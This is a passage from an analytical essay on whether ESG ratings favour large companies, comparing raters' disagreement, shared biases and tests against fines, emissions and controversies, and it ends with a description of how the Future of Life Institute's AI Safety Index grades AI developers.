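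Berg and colleagues suspect a commercial motive. Companies with good environmental and social scores went on to earn higher stock returns in the rewritten data, but not in the data Refinitiv first published, and a link to returns is useful to show investors. The six-week changes were small, so they probably matter little for the size effect. The 2020 change was large enough that a comparison of slopes from before and after it is partly a comparison of scoring rules.

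Two years after the change, more than 80 percent of the companies that had lost over 10 points were publishing sustainability reports, twice the earlier share. Companies that had lost points also improved their scores at another rater, S&P Global, and became more likely to answer its surveys. Kiesel and Schnitzler don't claim that the new rule caused this, because these companies had started to report more before Refinitiv announced it. A size effect that comes from missing reports should shrink as small companies start to report.

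### Small companies at MSCI

There are signs of this at another rater, MSCI. Its *ESG Credentials* reports that in June 2021, more than 25 percent of the companies in an index of small companies from developed countries had a better rating than a year earlier, up from 9 percent in June 2016. Over those five years, the share with one of the two highest grades rose from 8 to 15 percent, and the share with one of the two lowest fell from 22 to 13 percent.

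MSCI's ratings of small companies were clearly improving, but it is less clear whether small companies were catching up, because large companies' ratings may have risen too. Small companies may have started behaving better, or MSCI may have found more evidence of how they already behaved. MSCI mentions its growing use of alternative data, which would raise the ratings of small companies that had always behaved well but never reported it.

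### Where the effect is weak

Gregory (2024), in *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency*, presents the most serious challenge to a general size effect. Gregory compared several raters and found that larger companies score higher at all of them, but the strength of the relationship varies. When Gregory analyzed each combination of rater and industry separately, many showed no significant relationship between size and score.

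Gregory takes the variation between raters as a reason to doubt that legitimacy explains the size effect. As noted in the previous section, legitimacy alone can't account for this variation, which has to come from the raters' methods.

The combinations without a significant size effect are harder to interpret. Some may have an effect but contain too few companies for it to be significant, because splitting a sample leaves fewer companies in each group. With the usual 5 percent threshold, a correlation of 0.3 is significant among 50 companies but not among 40. Other combinations may really have no size effect, which an average over all industries would hide.

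Gregory also found that outliers produce part of the effect. Ordinary regression estimates the average score at each size, which a few extreme companies can change a lot. Quantile regression estimates the median or another chosen point of the distribution, which extreme companies affect much less. The two methods gave different answers, so the typical company's score may depend on size less than ordinary regression suggests. Funken also estimated averages, so the 11 points may overstate the effect for a typical company too, although Funken limited the influence of extreme values by pulling in the top and bottom 1 percent each year.

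*Do large companies have better environmental performance?* (2026) also finds a modest effect, among non-financial companies in mainland China from 2012 to 2021. It uses a Chinese rater's grades, converted to a scale from 1 to 9, and reports correlations of 0.253 with total assets, 0.268 with employees and 0.200 with revenue. If these are ordinary correlations, size accounts for only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in grades. The results hold across types of ownership and for both more and less polluting companies.

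The study wrongly describes Gregory as having found no significant relationship between size and ESG scores. Gregory found a positive relationship at every rater, which lost significance only within many of the smaller groups. The study's title is also misleading. Its outcome variable is a rating, so it shows that large Chinese companies get better grades, but not whether they have better environmental performance.

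In *The Unreasonable Attractiveness of More ESG Data*, Chen, von Behren and Mussalli find a statistically significant tendency for companies with more data to get better commercial ESG ratings, which they call a quantity bias. This fits Drempetic and colleagues' result for data availability.

### What the effect does to a portfolio

Even a moderate size effect can change which companies a fund buys. Akgun, Mudge and Townsend (2021) discuss this problem for small-cap investors in *How company size bias in ESG scores impacts the small cap investor*, and *Sustainability Matters* warns that such biases can tilt ESG portfolios in ways investors don't want.

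Suppose, in line with Funken's estimates, that companies with $3 billion in assets average 38 points and companies with $30 billion average 49. Suppose also that scores around each average follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18, which is about what remains after removing the effects of size and year. A fund that requires a score of 50 would accept 25 percent of the smaller companies and 48 percent of the larger ones, even though size accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in scores.

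### Why a better regression would not settle the cause

Funken's size regressions compare different companies with each other, so the 11 points are not a forecast of how a company's score would change as it grew. If a company with $10 billion in assets bought an equally large rival, the model would predict a score about 3 points higher for the merged company. The merger wouldn't make any factory cleaner, though it might put both companies' factories under one sustainability report. Large companies also differ from small ones in ways other than size. For example, they tend to be older, so they have had more time to write policies.

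Researchers can deal with some of this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything about the company that stays the same. But the effect of growth is then hard to estimate, because most companies have been publishing more every year whether they grew or not, and a company's assets usually change slowly.

The samples also contain only companies that a rater chose to cover. Nearly all are publicly traded, and even the small ones are large by ordinary standards, so extending Funken's curve down to a family firm with 40 employees would be a guess.

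More data and better controls, including one for disclosure, could reduce all of these problems without showing how much of the 11 points a larger company has earned. Researchers need evidence of conduct from outside the company's own reports to determine that, such as a regulator's record of its spills, fines or injuries.

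## Comparisons of several ESG raters on the same firms

Two raters scoring the same company for the same year judge the same conduct and, apart from any answers the company gave privately, have the same disclosures. Any gap between their scores must therefore come mostly from the raters. Comparing the scores can show how much a score depends on the rater and whether combining several raters would remove size bias, but it can't show which rater is right.

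### How far apart the raters are

In 2016, Chatterji and co-authors compared six raters, including KLD and Asset4, and found little agreement. *ESG In Corporate Filings* (Aldridge and Martin, 2022) reports that the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.53. The raters disagreed partly because they looked for different things. For example, KLD gave credit for products that benefit the environment, while FTSE4Good assessed procedures for finding and fixing environmental hazards.

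Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared KLD, MSCI, Sustainalytics, Refinitiv, S&P Global and Moody's on the 924 companies that all six rated in 2014. The correlations between their overall ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. The average correlation was 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance scores.

Aldridge and Martin wrongly take a correlation of 0.38 to mean that two raters agree 38 percent of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, two raters with a correlation of 0.54 put a random pair of companies in the same order about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

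Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, agree far more than ESG ratings do. Berg and colleagues put the correlation between credit ratings at 0.99, which means that two raters would put a pair of firms in the same order more than 95 percent of the time. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Peer Groups Matter*, cite a less extreme contrast from the *Wall Street Journal*, in which one credit rating accounts for about 82 percent of the variation in another, but one ESG rating accounts for only 13 percent. Credit raters have two advantages that ESG raters lack. Berg and colleagues point out that default is a fairly clear concept and that financial reporting standards have had a century to mature.

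The disagreement matters a lot to anyone picking the best companies. In an earlier draft, Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2020) counted the companies that all six raters placed in their top fifth. A fifth of the sample is 184 companies, but only 15 qualified.

However, the 924 companies averaged 73 points at Refinitiv, compared with 51 for all 4,013 companies it rated. Companies with six raters are probably large, so the correlations may not hold for small ones.

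### Taking the ratings apart

Two raters can disagree because they cover different topics (scope divergence), assess the same topic differently (measurement divergence), or give the same topics different importance (weight divergence). Berg and colleagues estimated how much each contributes to the disagreement.

To make the ratings comparable, Berg and colleagues first grouped the raters' indicators by topic. The six raters used 709 indicators in total, from 38 at Moody's to 282 at Refinitiv, and none matched exactly. Berg and colleagues created a category whenever at least two raters had an indicator on the same topic, which gave 64 categories. The water category, for example, has 11 indicators, including Refinitiv's on water recycling and MSCI's on managing water stress. Indicators on topics that only one rater covered stayed separate. Only ten categories had indicators from all six raters,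 and three raters had none on taxes.

Next, they averaged each rater's indicators within each category and ran a regression for each rater to find the non-negative category weights that best reproduced its published ratings. The re-created ratings accounted for 79 percent of the variation in MSCI's ratings and 90 to 99 percent for the other five raters. They gave a company zero for any category where it had no data, so their reconstruction itself penalizes non-disclosure.

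The gap between two re-created ratings, A − B, then splits into three parts:

- scope = (A's scores × A's weights, on topics only A covers) − (B's scores × B's weights, on topics only B covers)
- measurement = (A's scores − B's scores) × common weights, on topics both cover
- weight = the rest of the gap

The common weights are a compromise that Berg and colleagues estimated from both raters' data together.

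Here is an invented example of two raters scoring one company, where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation better. Both raters think the company does well on emissions. On labour practices, rater A looks at staff turnover, which is low, while rater B counts labour-related court cases, which are numerous. Only rater A covers taxes. The common weights are halfway between the two raters' weights.

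| | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight | Common weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Labour practices | 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Taxes | 1 | 0.2 | none | none | none |
| Overall rating | 1.0 | | −0.4 | | |

The gap is 1.4. Scope contributes 0.2, since A gives the company 1 × 0.2 for taxes and B gives nothing. Measurement contributes (1 − 1) × 0.4 for emissions and (1 + 1) × 0.5 for labour practices, for a total of 1.0. The remaining 0.2 is weight divergence, because A gives more weight than B does to emissions, where both raters think the company does well. On labour practices, the departures from the common weight lower both ratings by 0.2, so they don't affect the gap. Measurement therefore accounts for 71 percent of the gap, and scope and weight for 14 percent each.

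The 2020 draft also breaks down the rating gap for a real company, Barrick Gold. Refinitiv rated it 0.52 standard deviations above average, and KLD rated it 1.10 below. The re-created ratings differ by 1.60, of which 0.77 comes from differences in measurement, 0.42 from weight and 0.41 from scope. About a third of the gap comes from the raters' different views of executive pay.

Across all companies and 15 pairs of raters, measurement accounted for 56 percent of the divergence, scope for 38 percent and weight for 6 percent. So if raters agreed on which topics to include and how to weight them, more than half of the divergence would remain.

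Individual pairs of raters differ widely from these averages. Scope accounted for 81 percent of the divergence between KLD and MSCI, which have the same owner and probably similar data. Measurement accounted for 79 percent of the divergence between Moody's and Refinitiv. MSCI was the only rater for which scope contributed most to the divergence, because it also scores how exposed each company is to an issue and the other raters have no equivalent.

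The low figure for weight is the most reliable of the three. The line between scope and measurement depends on how broad the categories are. If Berg and colleagues had required identical indicators, all of the divergence would have counted as scope. When they used 26 broader categories from an accounting standards body, measurement's share rose to 60 percent. In a regression-based analysis, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight was still minor.

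Some of the measurement divergence is over plain facts. Whether the chief executive also chairs the board is a matter of public record, but the raters' scores for it had a correlation of only 0.59. For water, the average correlation was 0.36. On lobbying, Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores were negatively correlated, so a company that scored well with one tended to score badly with the other.

The split also doesn't isolate the effect of a company's comparison group, which Kim and colleagues study. Refinitiv puts British American Tobacco in food and beverages. MSCI and S&P Global both put it in tobacco, but in 2014 MSCI's tobacco group had 36 companies and S&P Global's had nine. In simulations using identical raw data from Refinitiv and S&P Global, differences in comparison groups produced about 30 percent of the divergence between industry-level scores when measurement differences were small.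 They matter less for individual companies. Differences in how raters score whole industries explain about 5 percent of the variation in overall ratings and 10 percent in environmental ratings.

The choice of peer group can also change the size effect. If larger companies tend to score higher, a mid-sized tobacco company will rank worse among nine very large companies than among 36 companies of all sizes.

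### The rater effect

A rater who thinks well of a company overall may score it generously in every category. To test for this rater effect, Berg and colleagues put all six raters' category scores into one regression. Which company a score belonged to explained 22 percent of the variation by itself. Letting each company's average differ from rater to rater raised this to 38 percent.

Raters may also all agree that a company is good on water and bad on labour practices. When the regression allowed for this, it explained 47 percent of the variation without the rater effect and 62 percent with it. In both comparisons, the rater effect accounts for about 15 percent of the variation.

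Some of that would appear even if the raters had no real effect, because a regression always fits better with thousands more averages to adjust. With 924 companies, six raters and ten shared categories, chance alone would add roughly 6 or 7 percentage points, so the true effect is probably closer to 10 percent than 15.

A second test also suggests that scores within a rater move together. If they do, a few categories should predict the overall rating. A tenth of the categories explained 75 percent of the variation in ratings at S&P Global but, in the 2020 draft, only 13 percent at MSCI, so the effect differs a lot between raters.

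Berg and colleagues suggest that the rater effect arises because analysts specialise in companies instead of topics, so their impression of a company on one topic carries over to others. They also learned from S&P Global that some raters won't give a company a good score on an indicator if it left the matching question blank, whatever its practices are. A small company with nobody to fill in questionnaires would then score badly across many of such a rater's categories. That part of the rater effect would come from a penalty for non-disclosure, not from analysts' impressions.

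### More disclosure, more disagreement

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that raters disagree more about companies that publish more information, the opposite of what we would expect if they disagreed because they lacked information. The paper used ratings of 5,637 companies from 2004 to 2016 by MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters (now LSEG), all on a scale from 0 to 100. It measured disagreement as the standard deviation of a company's ratings in a given year, which averaged 12.3 points.

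When a company's Bloomberg disclosure score rose by one standard deviation, raters' disagreement about the company rose by 1.4 points, or 11 percent of the average disagreement. This estimate compares each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies can't explain it. When a country or stock exchange made ESG disclosure compulsory, disagreement about the affected companies also rose relative to disagreement about companies elsewhere. This makes it less likely that companies' choices about when to disclose explain the result, although Christensen and colleagues warn that much of this evidence comes from a few countries.

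They offer two explanations. The first is that more disclosure gives raters more measures to choose from. If a company publishes only its rate of injuries that cause missed work, every rater will use that. If it also publishes deaths and lost workdays, raters may choose differently. The second is that raters can interpret the same number differently, whereas they tend to fill in a missing number using similar rules of thumb. They assume the worst if most of the industry reports the item, and the industry average if hardly any companies do.

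The software company Workday expanded its sustainability report from 54 to 98 pages for 2015. Afterwards, Thomson Reuters raised Workday's environmental score, MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged.

Most of the result came from environmental and social disclosures. Christensen and colleagues think governance disclosures mattered less because people largely agree on what good governance is. That is hard to reconcile with Berg and colleagues' finding that raters agree least on governance. In the version published in 2022, Christensen and colleagues add that raters disagree more about outcomes, which fits the idea that numbers need more interpretation.

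The explanation about blanks also depends on raters treating them the same way, which they don't always do. Since 2020, LSEG has scored many blanks as zero while MSCI has appeared to assume the average, so blanks may now also cause raters to disagree. Kim and colleagues found that raters' industry-level scores differ more for private companies, which disclose less.

In Christensen and colleagues' data, raters also disagreed less about smaller companies. This doesn't show that they rate small companies more accurately, because three raters who all mark down a small company for the same missing report will agree closely and may all be wrong.

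### When the choice of rater changes who looks like a greenwasher

The choice of rater can also change the conclusions of research on greenwashing, which means appearing greener than one's conduct justifies. In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) studied 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industrials and utilities. They compared each company with its sector on talk, measured by its grade from CDP, a non-profit that scores companies' answers to a climate questionnaire, and on conduct, measured by its carbon emissions per euro of revenue. They classed a company as a greenwasher if its talk exceeded its conduct.

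Members of leading national share indexes, such as the FTSE 100 and the DAX 40, had gaps 0.78 points wider than other companies (the standard deviation of the gap was 1.27). When Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki replaced the CDP grade with LSEG's environmental score for the same 200 companies, index membership was no longer associated with a wider gap. Companies that used more renewable energy had narrower gaps with either measure.

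Index members are mostly a country's largest listed companies, so a study using CDP would find that prominent companies oversell themselves, while a study using LSEG would not. The choice of rater also changes how much each company appears to oversell itself, so the same company can count as a greenwasher under one rater but not the other.

The result doesn't show which rater has less size bias. All 200 companies were large, and LSEG's score measures more than what companies say, since it also rewards low emissions. The statistical model was selected from 421 specifications, although its four main variables had a basis in theory.

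### Errors that raters share

It might seem that raters who disagree this much can't have a bias in common. But disagreement and shared bias are separate problems, and a simple model shows how both can occur together:

score = conduct + shared size bias + the rater's own error.

Suppose a company's rating is the sum of its conduct, undeserved credit for its size, and the rater's own error, with standard deviations of 12, 5 and 12 points. Suppose also that these are all unrelated, as are the errors of different raters. Two raters then share the variance from conduct and size, which is 12² + 5² = 169, out of a total of 169 + 12² = 313. Their correlation is 169/313 = 0.54, the average that Berg and colleagues found.

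Averaging raters shrinks their own errors, because one rater's error is often in the opposite direction to another's. It leaves the size bias unchanged.

| Raters averaged | Size bias (points) | Remaining own error (points) | Total error (points) | Correlation of the average with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.9 | 7 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 5 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 0.38 |

The average of six raters is much more accurate than any one of them, but it also tracks size more closely, because averaging reduces the noise that obscures the size bias. You can't detect the bias from the correlation between raters either, because the correlation would still be 0.54 if there were no size bias and conduct had a standard deviation of 13.

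ESG raters seem to share a size effect. Gregory found that every rater scored larger companies higher, though by different amounts. Averaging their scores gives an average size effect, and would remove the bias only if some raters favoured small companies enough to offset the others.

Asset managers' own scoring models provide similar evidence. In early 2024, 64 such models, built by 45 managers in Europe and North America, had an average correlation of 0.38 with each other. The median of the 64 scores was similar for small, mid-sized and large companies, but lower for the very smallest. Those companies may really behave worse. If they don't, taking the median did not remove the bias, even though the models disagreed with each other more than the commercial raters did.

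A shared bias toward large firms could also explain part of the agreement between raters. They agree most on environmental scores and least on governance scores, and Funken's size effects at Refinitiv follow the same order, though a pattern across only three pillars is weak evidence. Likewise, the 22 percent of variation that depends only on the company could come from generally good conduct or from generally thorough reporting.

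Raters are likely to share errors because they read the same sustainability reports. Most ESG measurement has also covered companies' activities more than their outcomes, as George Serafeim, one of Christensen's co-authors, writes in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ESG*. If large companies have more programmes to report, every rater that counts programmes will favour them. AI lab scorecards may likewise agree with one another because the people who compile them read the same published policies. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon later helped develop a statistical correction for noise that also depends on raters' errors being independent.

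Berg and colleagues warn that averaging may be problematic because the rater effect means discrepancies aren't random. If a rater's opinion of a company affects every category score it gives that company, averaging in more categories from the same rater won't remove that opinion's influence.

### Disagreement as a difference in values

Some disagreement between raters is legitimate because their users want different things. A pension fund may worry about climate lawsuits while a religious charity objects to weapons, and raters who all agreed would serve one of them badly. Berg and colleagues write that a variety of opinions may be desirable on scope and weight, which together account for 44 percent of the divergence.

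Values can also affect measurement. Someone who cares about job security may judge labour practices by staff turnover, while someone who cares about workers' rights may judge them by court cases. But values can't explain why raters disagree about facts such as who chairs a board.

The defence also does little to justify size bias. Investors who want to reward openness can use Bloomberg's disclosure score, but those who want to know how companies treat their workers have no reason to prefer a rating that penalises a good small employer for leaving a questionnaire blank.

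## Tests of ESG scores against what firms did

Several researchers have compared ESG scores with evidence that doesn't come from companies' own sustainability reports, such as fines, pollution data or news of wrongdoing. If larger companies deserve their higher scores, companies with high scores should have better records on these measures.

### Pollution and penalties

In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009) ran one of the first such tests, on KLD's environmental ratings. KLD separately recorded up to seven "strengths" for each company, such as a strong pollution prevention programme, and up to seven "concerns", such as substantial emissions. In their 2007 draft, Chatterji and colleagues compared the ratings of 588 large American companies from 1991 to 2003 with the toxic chemicals the companies reported to the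 Environmental Protection Agency, their penalties under nine federal environmental laws, and their major spills.

The concerns helped predict companies' environmental performance. Among companies of similar size in the same industry, those with one more concern had nearly three times the toxic emissions and 69 percent more in penalties two years later. Their chance of a major spill was 16.6 percent, compared with 14.0 percent. When Chatterji and colleagues also controlled for a company's earlier emissions, the gap in emissions fell to 33 percent, so much of the original gap came from heavy polluters continuing to pollute heavily.

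The strengths predicted none of these outcomes. Companies that KLD credited with strong pollution prevention did not pollute significantly less than others. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns (a correlation of 0.25). This weakens the case for any rating that relies on programmes and policies, which are also the easiest things for a large sustainability department to supply. But the study measured only harm, and only at American sites, so it would have missed the benefits of a cleaner product.

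The concerns also had a size bias, against large companies. Of the 31 companies with the highest total emissions, KLD had flagged 81 percent for substantial emissions. Of the 32 with the highest emissions per dollar of sales, it had flagged only 53 percent. The figures for penalties were 68 and 49 percent. The groups are small, but KLD seems to have been better at spotting big polluters than at spotting companies that polluted a lot for their size.

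KLD could also have predicted emissions better with public data. A company's size, industry and past emissions explained 83 percent of the variation in its later emissions. Replacing past emissions with KLD's 14 items lowered that to about 75 percent. Adding the 14 items to past emissions improved the prediction by only 0.1 percentage points.

### Whether scores follow conduct or disclosure

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, put conduct and disclosure into the same regression. They took ESG scores from KLD and Asset4 (now owned by LSEG), and measured conduct by federal penalties and carbon emissions per dollar of revenue. The penalties came from Violation Tracker, a database run by the non-profit Good Jobs First. It covers cases from more than 50 agencies, most often involving breaches of workplace safety rules.

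The regression compares each company with itself over time. The table shows what the Asset4 estimates imply, based on 9,201 company-years.

| Change at a company | Change in its Asset4 score (points) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg disclosure score rises by 10 | +3.5 | Yes |
| Company starts publishing its direct carbon emissions | +3.9 | Yes |
| Sales double | +1.4 | Yes |
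| Federal penalties go from zero to $20,000 | +0.3 | No |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of penalties rules out a drop in the score of more than about 0.2 points, even for a $1 million fine. Companies with higher emissions per dollar of revenue didn't score lower either, and if anything scored slightly higher. So a company could gain far more points by publishing its emissions than it would lose by paying a large fine.

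KLD's scores also rose with disclosure and weren't related to penalties, but they didn't rise significantly with sales. The link between sales and Asset4's scores therefore comes from that rater's method or what it covers. The link remained when Raghunandan and Rajgopal held several measures of disclosure constant, so either those measures miss some disclosure, or growing companies improve in ways that aren't reflected in fines and carbon emissions.

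Raghunandan and Rajgopal's regression compares each company with itself over time. It shows that ESG scores barely change when a company's compliance record changes, which is a narrower finding than their conclusion that scores don't correlate with compliance records. Companies with higher scores could still have better records on average, because the regression ignores lasting differences between companies, such as when one has always been safer than another and has always scored higher.

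They also compared the 2010 to 2018 holdings of 147 American mutual funds that called themselves ESG funds with those of 2,428 other funds run by the same managers. The ESG funds held companies with higher ESG scores, but they also had 3.8 percentage points more of their money in companies that had broken labour laws that year. The average across all the funds was 37 percent. The ESG funds had 2.3 points less of their money in companies that had broken consumer protection laws.

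The size effect could explain the labour result, because Raghunandan and Rajgopal's main comparison adjusts for the industries a fund invests in but not for company size. A fund that buys highly scored companies gets large ones, and large companies have more workplaces where an inspector can find something wrong. The carbon results are harder to explain this way. ESG funds had 9 percentage points more of their money in companies that published their direct emissions, but those emissions were no lower per dollar of revenue.

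Other evidence also connects scores to what companies write. Oehler and Neuss (2025), in *ESG disclosure vs. ESG ratings*, counted ESG-related words in the annual reports of listed German companies, using a word list drawn from twelve academic studies and the UN's development goals. The counts explained a substantial part of several raters' scores. Counting every repetition of a word explained the scores better than noting only whether it appeared.

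A word count doesn't show whether a report is true. However, a company that does more also has more to write about, so the result doesn't prove that companies can get a good score through writing alone. Oehler and Neuss's word counts explained less of the MSCI KLD rating than of the others, even with words taken from MSCI's own guidelines.

### Recorded controversies

Funken sorted companies into fifths by ESG score and counted each fifth's controversies in Refinitiv's own database, which contains 31,963 entries from 2002 to 2021. The count by overall score covers 22,462 of those entries. The count for each pillar includes only controversies on that pillar's topics.

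| Score used for sorting | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth | Share in the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 829 | 1,207 | 2,220 | 3,621 | 14,585 | 65% |
| Environmental | 9 | 9 | 44 | 93 | 490 | 76% |
| Social | 346 | 1,022 | 1,922 | 4,026 | 12,619 | 63% |
| Governance | 293 | 346 | 272 | 368 | 592 | 32% |

The top fifth of companies by score had nearly two-thirds of the controversies. If scores tracked conduct and the press reported on every company equally, these companies should have had the fewest.

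Funken's main explanation is that large companies get more press attention. They also score higher, so high scores and controversies would occur together even if all companies behaved the same. The pattern across pillars fits this explanation. Controversies are most concentrated among the top-scored companies on the environmental pillar and least on governance, and the effect of size on Refinitiv's scores is also largest for the environment and smallest for governance.

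The entries also measure attention more than the number of misdeeds. Google's purchase of Fitbit produced three entries in the European Union, because a consumer organisation and the European Commission each responded. Twenty of Volkswagen's 23 business ethics controversies in 2017 were about the emissions scandal that had begun two years earlier. Facebook went from 25 controversies in 2017 to 109 in 2018, when the press reported that Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook users' data to profile voters.

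Differences in total assets probably don't fully explain why better-scored companies had more controversies. The largest fifth of companies by total assets had 2.7 times as many controversies as the smallest fifth, while the best-scored fifth had 18 times as many as the worst-scored. The two counts don't cover exactly the same companies, but the gap is big. Fame, which total assets measure badly, may explain part of it. Alphabet and Apple had the most controversies, ahead of banks with far larger balance sheets. Criticized companies may also publish new policies in response, which would raise their scores. These counts also can't rule out that well-scored companies really do behave worse.

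Serafeim and Yoon's results were more favourable to the raters. Companies with higher scores from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters tended to get more positive ESG news, according to Mirova's *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News*. This doesn't necessarily contradict Funken, who counted only bad news, because a famous company can have both more bad stories and more good ones than an obscure company.

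Reports of greenwashing have the same problem as controversies. *Measuring ESG Risk in Supply Networks* (2026) cites a study in which better-rated companies had more reported cases of greenwashing. Mirova also describes cases clustering among companies with very high scores, but warns that the incident data come disproportionately from English-language coverage of large European companies.

### Scores for impact on the UN development goals

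Another approach is to change what the score measures while keeping the companies and the regression the same. In *Sustainability Matters*, He, Lohre and van Zanten (2025) did this with 20,693 company-years from 2010 to 2022. They first confirmed the size effect in Refinitiv's ESG scores, then replaced those scores with ratings of how companies affect the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as clean water and gender equality.

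The asset manager Robeco produces these ratings by scoring what a company sells (water systems count in its favour, thermal coal against it), then how it operates, then its controversies. The ratings run from −3 to +3. The table converts He, Lohre and van Zanten's estimates to a common scale from 0 to 100.

| Score | Difference for a company with ten times the assets (points) |
|---|---|
| Refinitiv ESG score | +8.6 |
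| MSCI ESG score, 2023 only | +1.7 to +2.7 |
| Robeco development-goal score | −2.5 |
| Robeco development-goal score without controversies | −1.2 |
| MSCI development-goal score, 2023 only | −1.2 |

Larger companies get slightly lower scores from Robeco. The effect is also negative when size is measured by employees or revenue, but not significantly different from zero when it is measured by market value. Leaving out controversies at least halved the negative slopes, which suggests that much of the disadvantage for large companies came from recorded scandals.

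The size effect in MSCI's ESG score was at most about a third as large as in Refinitiv's, and it was statistically significant only when the regression included a separate term for companies from developed markets. The MSCI test was less precise because it used a single year and about 2,650 companies. But we would expect a weaker effect, because MSCI treats missing data less harshly.

All three researchers have ties to Robeco, whose score comes out well in the comparison. The check with MSCI's development-goal data makes the result more credible, but it isn't fully independent. MSCI doesn't publish an overall score across the goals, so He, Lohre and van Zanten combined its 17 scores using Robeco's rule.

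That rule may itself work against large companies. If a company scores below zero on any goal, its worst score becomes its total. Suppose each line of business has a 10 percent chance of harming some goal. A company with one line has a 10 percent chance of a negative total, while a company with five separate lines has a 41 percent chance, even though each line is equally clean. This penalty could hide a real advantage for large companies.

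The study is also a weak test of disclosure. It found that sustainability reporting made no significant difference to the Robeco score, but there were hardly any non-reporters for comparison. In 99 percent of the company-years, the company already had a report that followed the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines, a widely used standard. For the same reason, Refinitiv's size effect in this sample can't come mainly from companies that publish nothing.

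He, Lohre and van Zanten conclude from their results that size does not drive sustainability performance. That would follow if both scores measured the same conduct, but the correlation between them is −0.02. Large companies may manage their risks better even if what they sell is no less harmful.

In the earlier model, this means that p, the improvement in conduct that comes with size, can be positive for one kind of conduct and zero for another, so the difference between the two scores' slopes can't be read as size bias. But the result does show that a sustainability score need not have a size effect. An investor who wants to limit harm has no reason to accept a preference for large companies from a score that measures something else.

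### Large companies leave longer records

Large companies have longer records of misconduct partly because they have more sites. Researchers can correct for this by dividing incidents by sales or employees, but that doesn't correct for how closely people watch each company.

Suppose two companies are equally careful, and each averages 0.1 incidents per site a year. One has 100 sites, and outsiders notice 60 percent of its incidents. The other has a single site, and outsiders notice 20 percent. The large company's record then grows by an average of 6 incidents a year and the small one's by 0.02. Per site, the large company looks three times worse, with 0.06 recorded incidents a year against 0.02.

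Official records can have the same bias because they leave out small events. The spill data that Chatterji and colleagues used include only spills of more than 10,000 gallons of oil or 10,000 pounds of chemicals. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists only work stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers, so a company with 900 employees could have a strike every year and never appear on the list.

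Funken checked Refinitiv's record of American strikes against the Bureau's list. The totals for 2002 to 2021 were almost the same, at 300 and 311, but the strikes recorded for 2017 were mostly different. Refinitiv recorded strikes at 27 companies that year and the Bureau listed seven organisations, with only AT&T on both lists. This is partly because the Bureau also covers public employers such as cities and universities.

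Carbon data have a different weakness. Raghunandan and Rajgopal took theirs from Trucost, a data company. Only 20 percent of the companies in its North American database disclose their emissions, and Trucost estimates figures for many of the rest. If a small company has cut its emissions but hasn't disclosed the cut, an estimate is unlikely to show it. The carbon data are meant to be an independent measure of conduct, but they then depend on disclosure, just as the ESG score does.

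Closer scrutiny of large companies makes ESG scores look less accurate than they are. Funken's counts by fifth are the most exposed to this bias, and when the scores were adjusted for size and missing data, the adjusted scores were better at indicating controversies. The comparisons by Chatterji and colleagues were less exposed because they were between companies of similar size, as was Raghunandan and Rajgopal's regression that compared each company with itself. But scrutiny also varies among companies of the same size, and it can jump after a company's first scandal. Inspections of randomly chosen sites would avoid most of this bias, but none of these studies had data from such inspections.

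## Company size, survey response and grades in AI lab scorecards

ESG researchers can compare thousands of companies, but the main scorecards of AI companies cover between 9 and 16. That is too few for a regression to separate conduct from disclosure. With so few companies, though, we can examine the evidence behind each one's grade.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). Safety frameworks are companies' published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Existential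 safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, news reports and test results. On April 20 they emailed the companies a 35-question survey, with nearly half the questions about whistleblowing. Answering is voluntary, but it is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so a company can earn credit just for replying.

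Seven reviewers then give letter grades, each only in the domains they know well. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

Reviewers choose their own weights within a domain, but averaging the domains also affects how much each indicator counts. If a reviewer weighted all indicators in a domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten information sharing indicators 1/60. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so whistleblowing would account for an eighth of a company's overall score.

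Most of the 37 indicators depend on what companies publish or tell the Future of Life Institute. The main exceptions are four sets of benchmark results, reported safety incidents, military use and the company's record with whistleblowers. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify companies' claims, and assumes that official reports are truthful.

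LSEG has a fixed rule that scores missing data as zero. The institute lets its reviewers decide how to treat missing data, and they disagreed. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three got an F in governance, which is close to what LSEG's rule would have produced.

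### Size of the parent or size of the AI business

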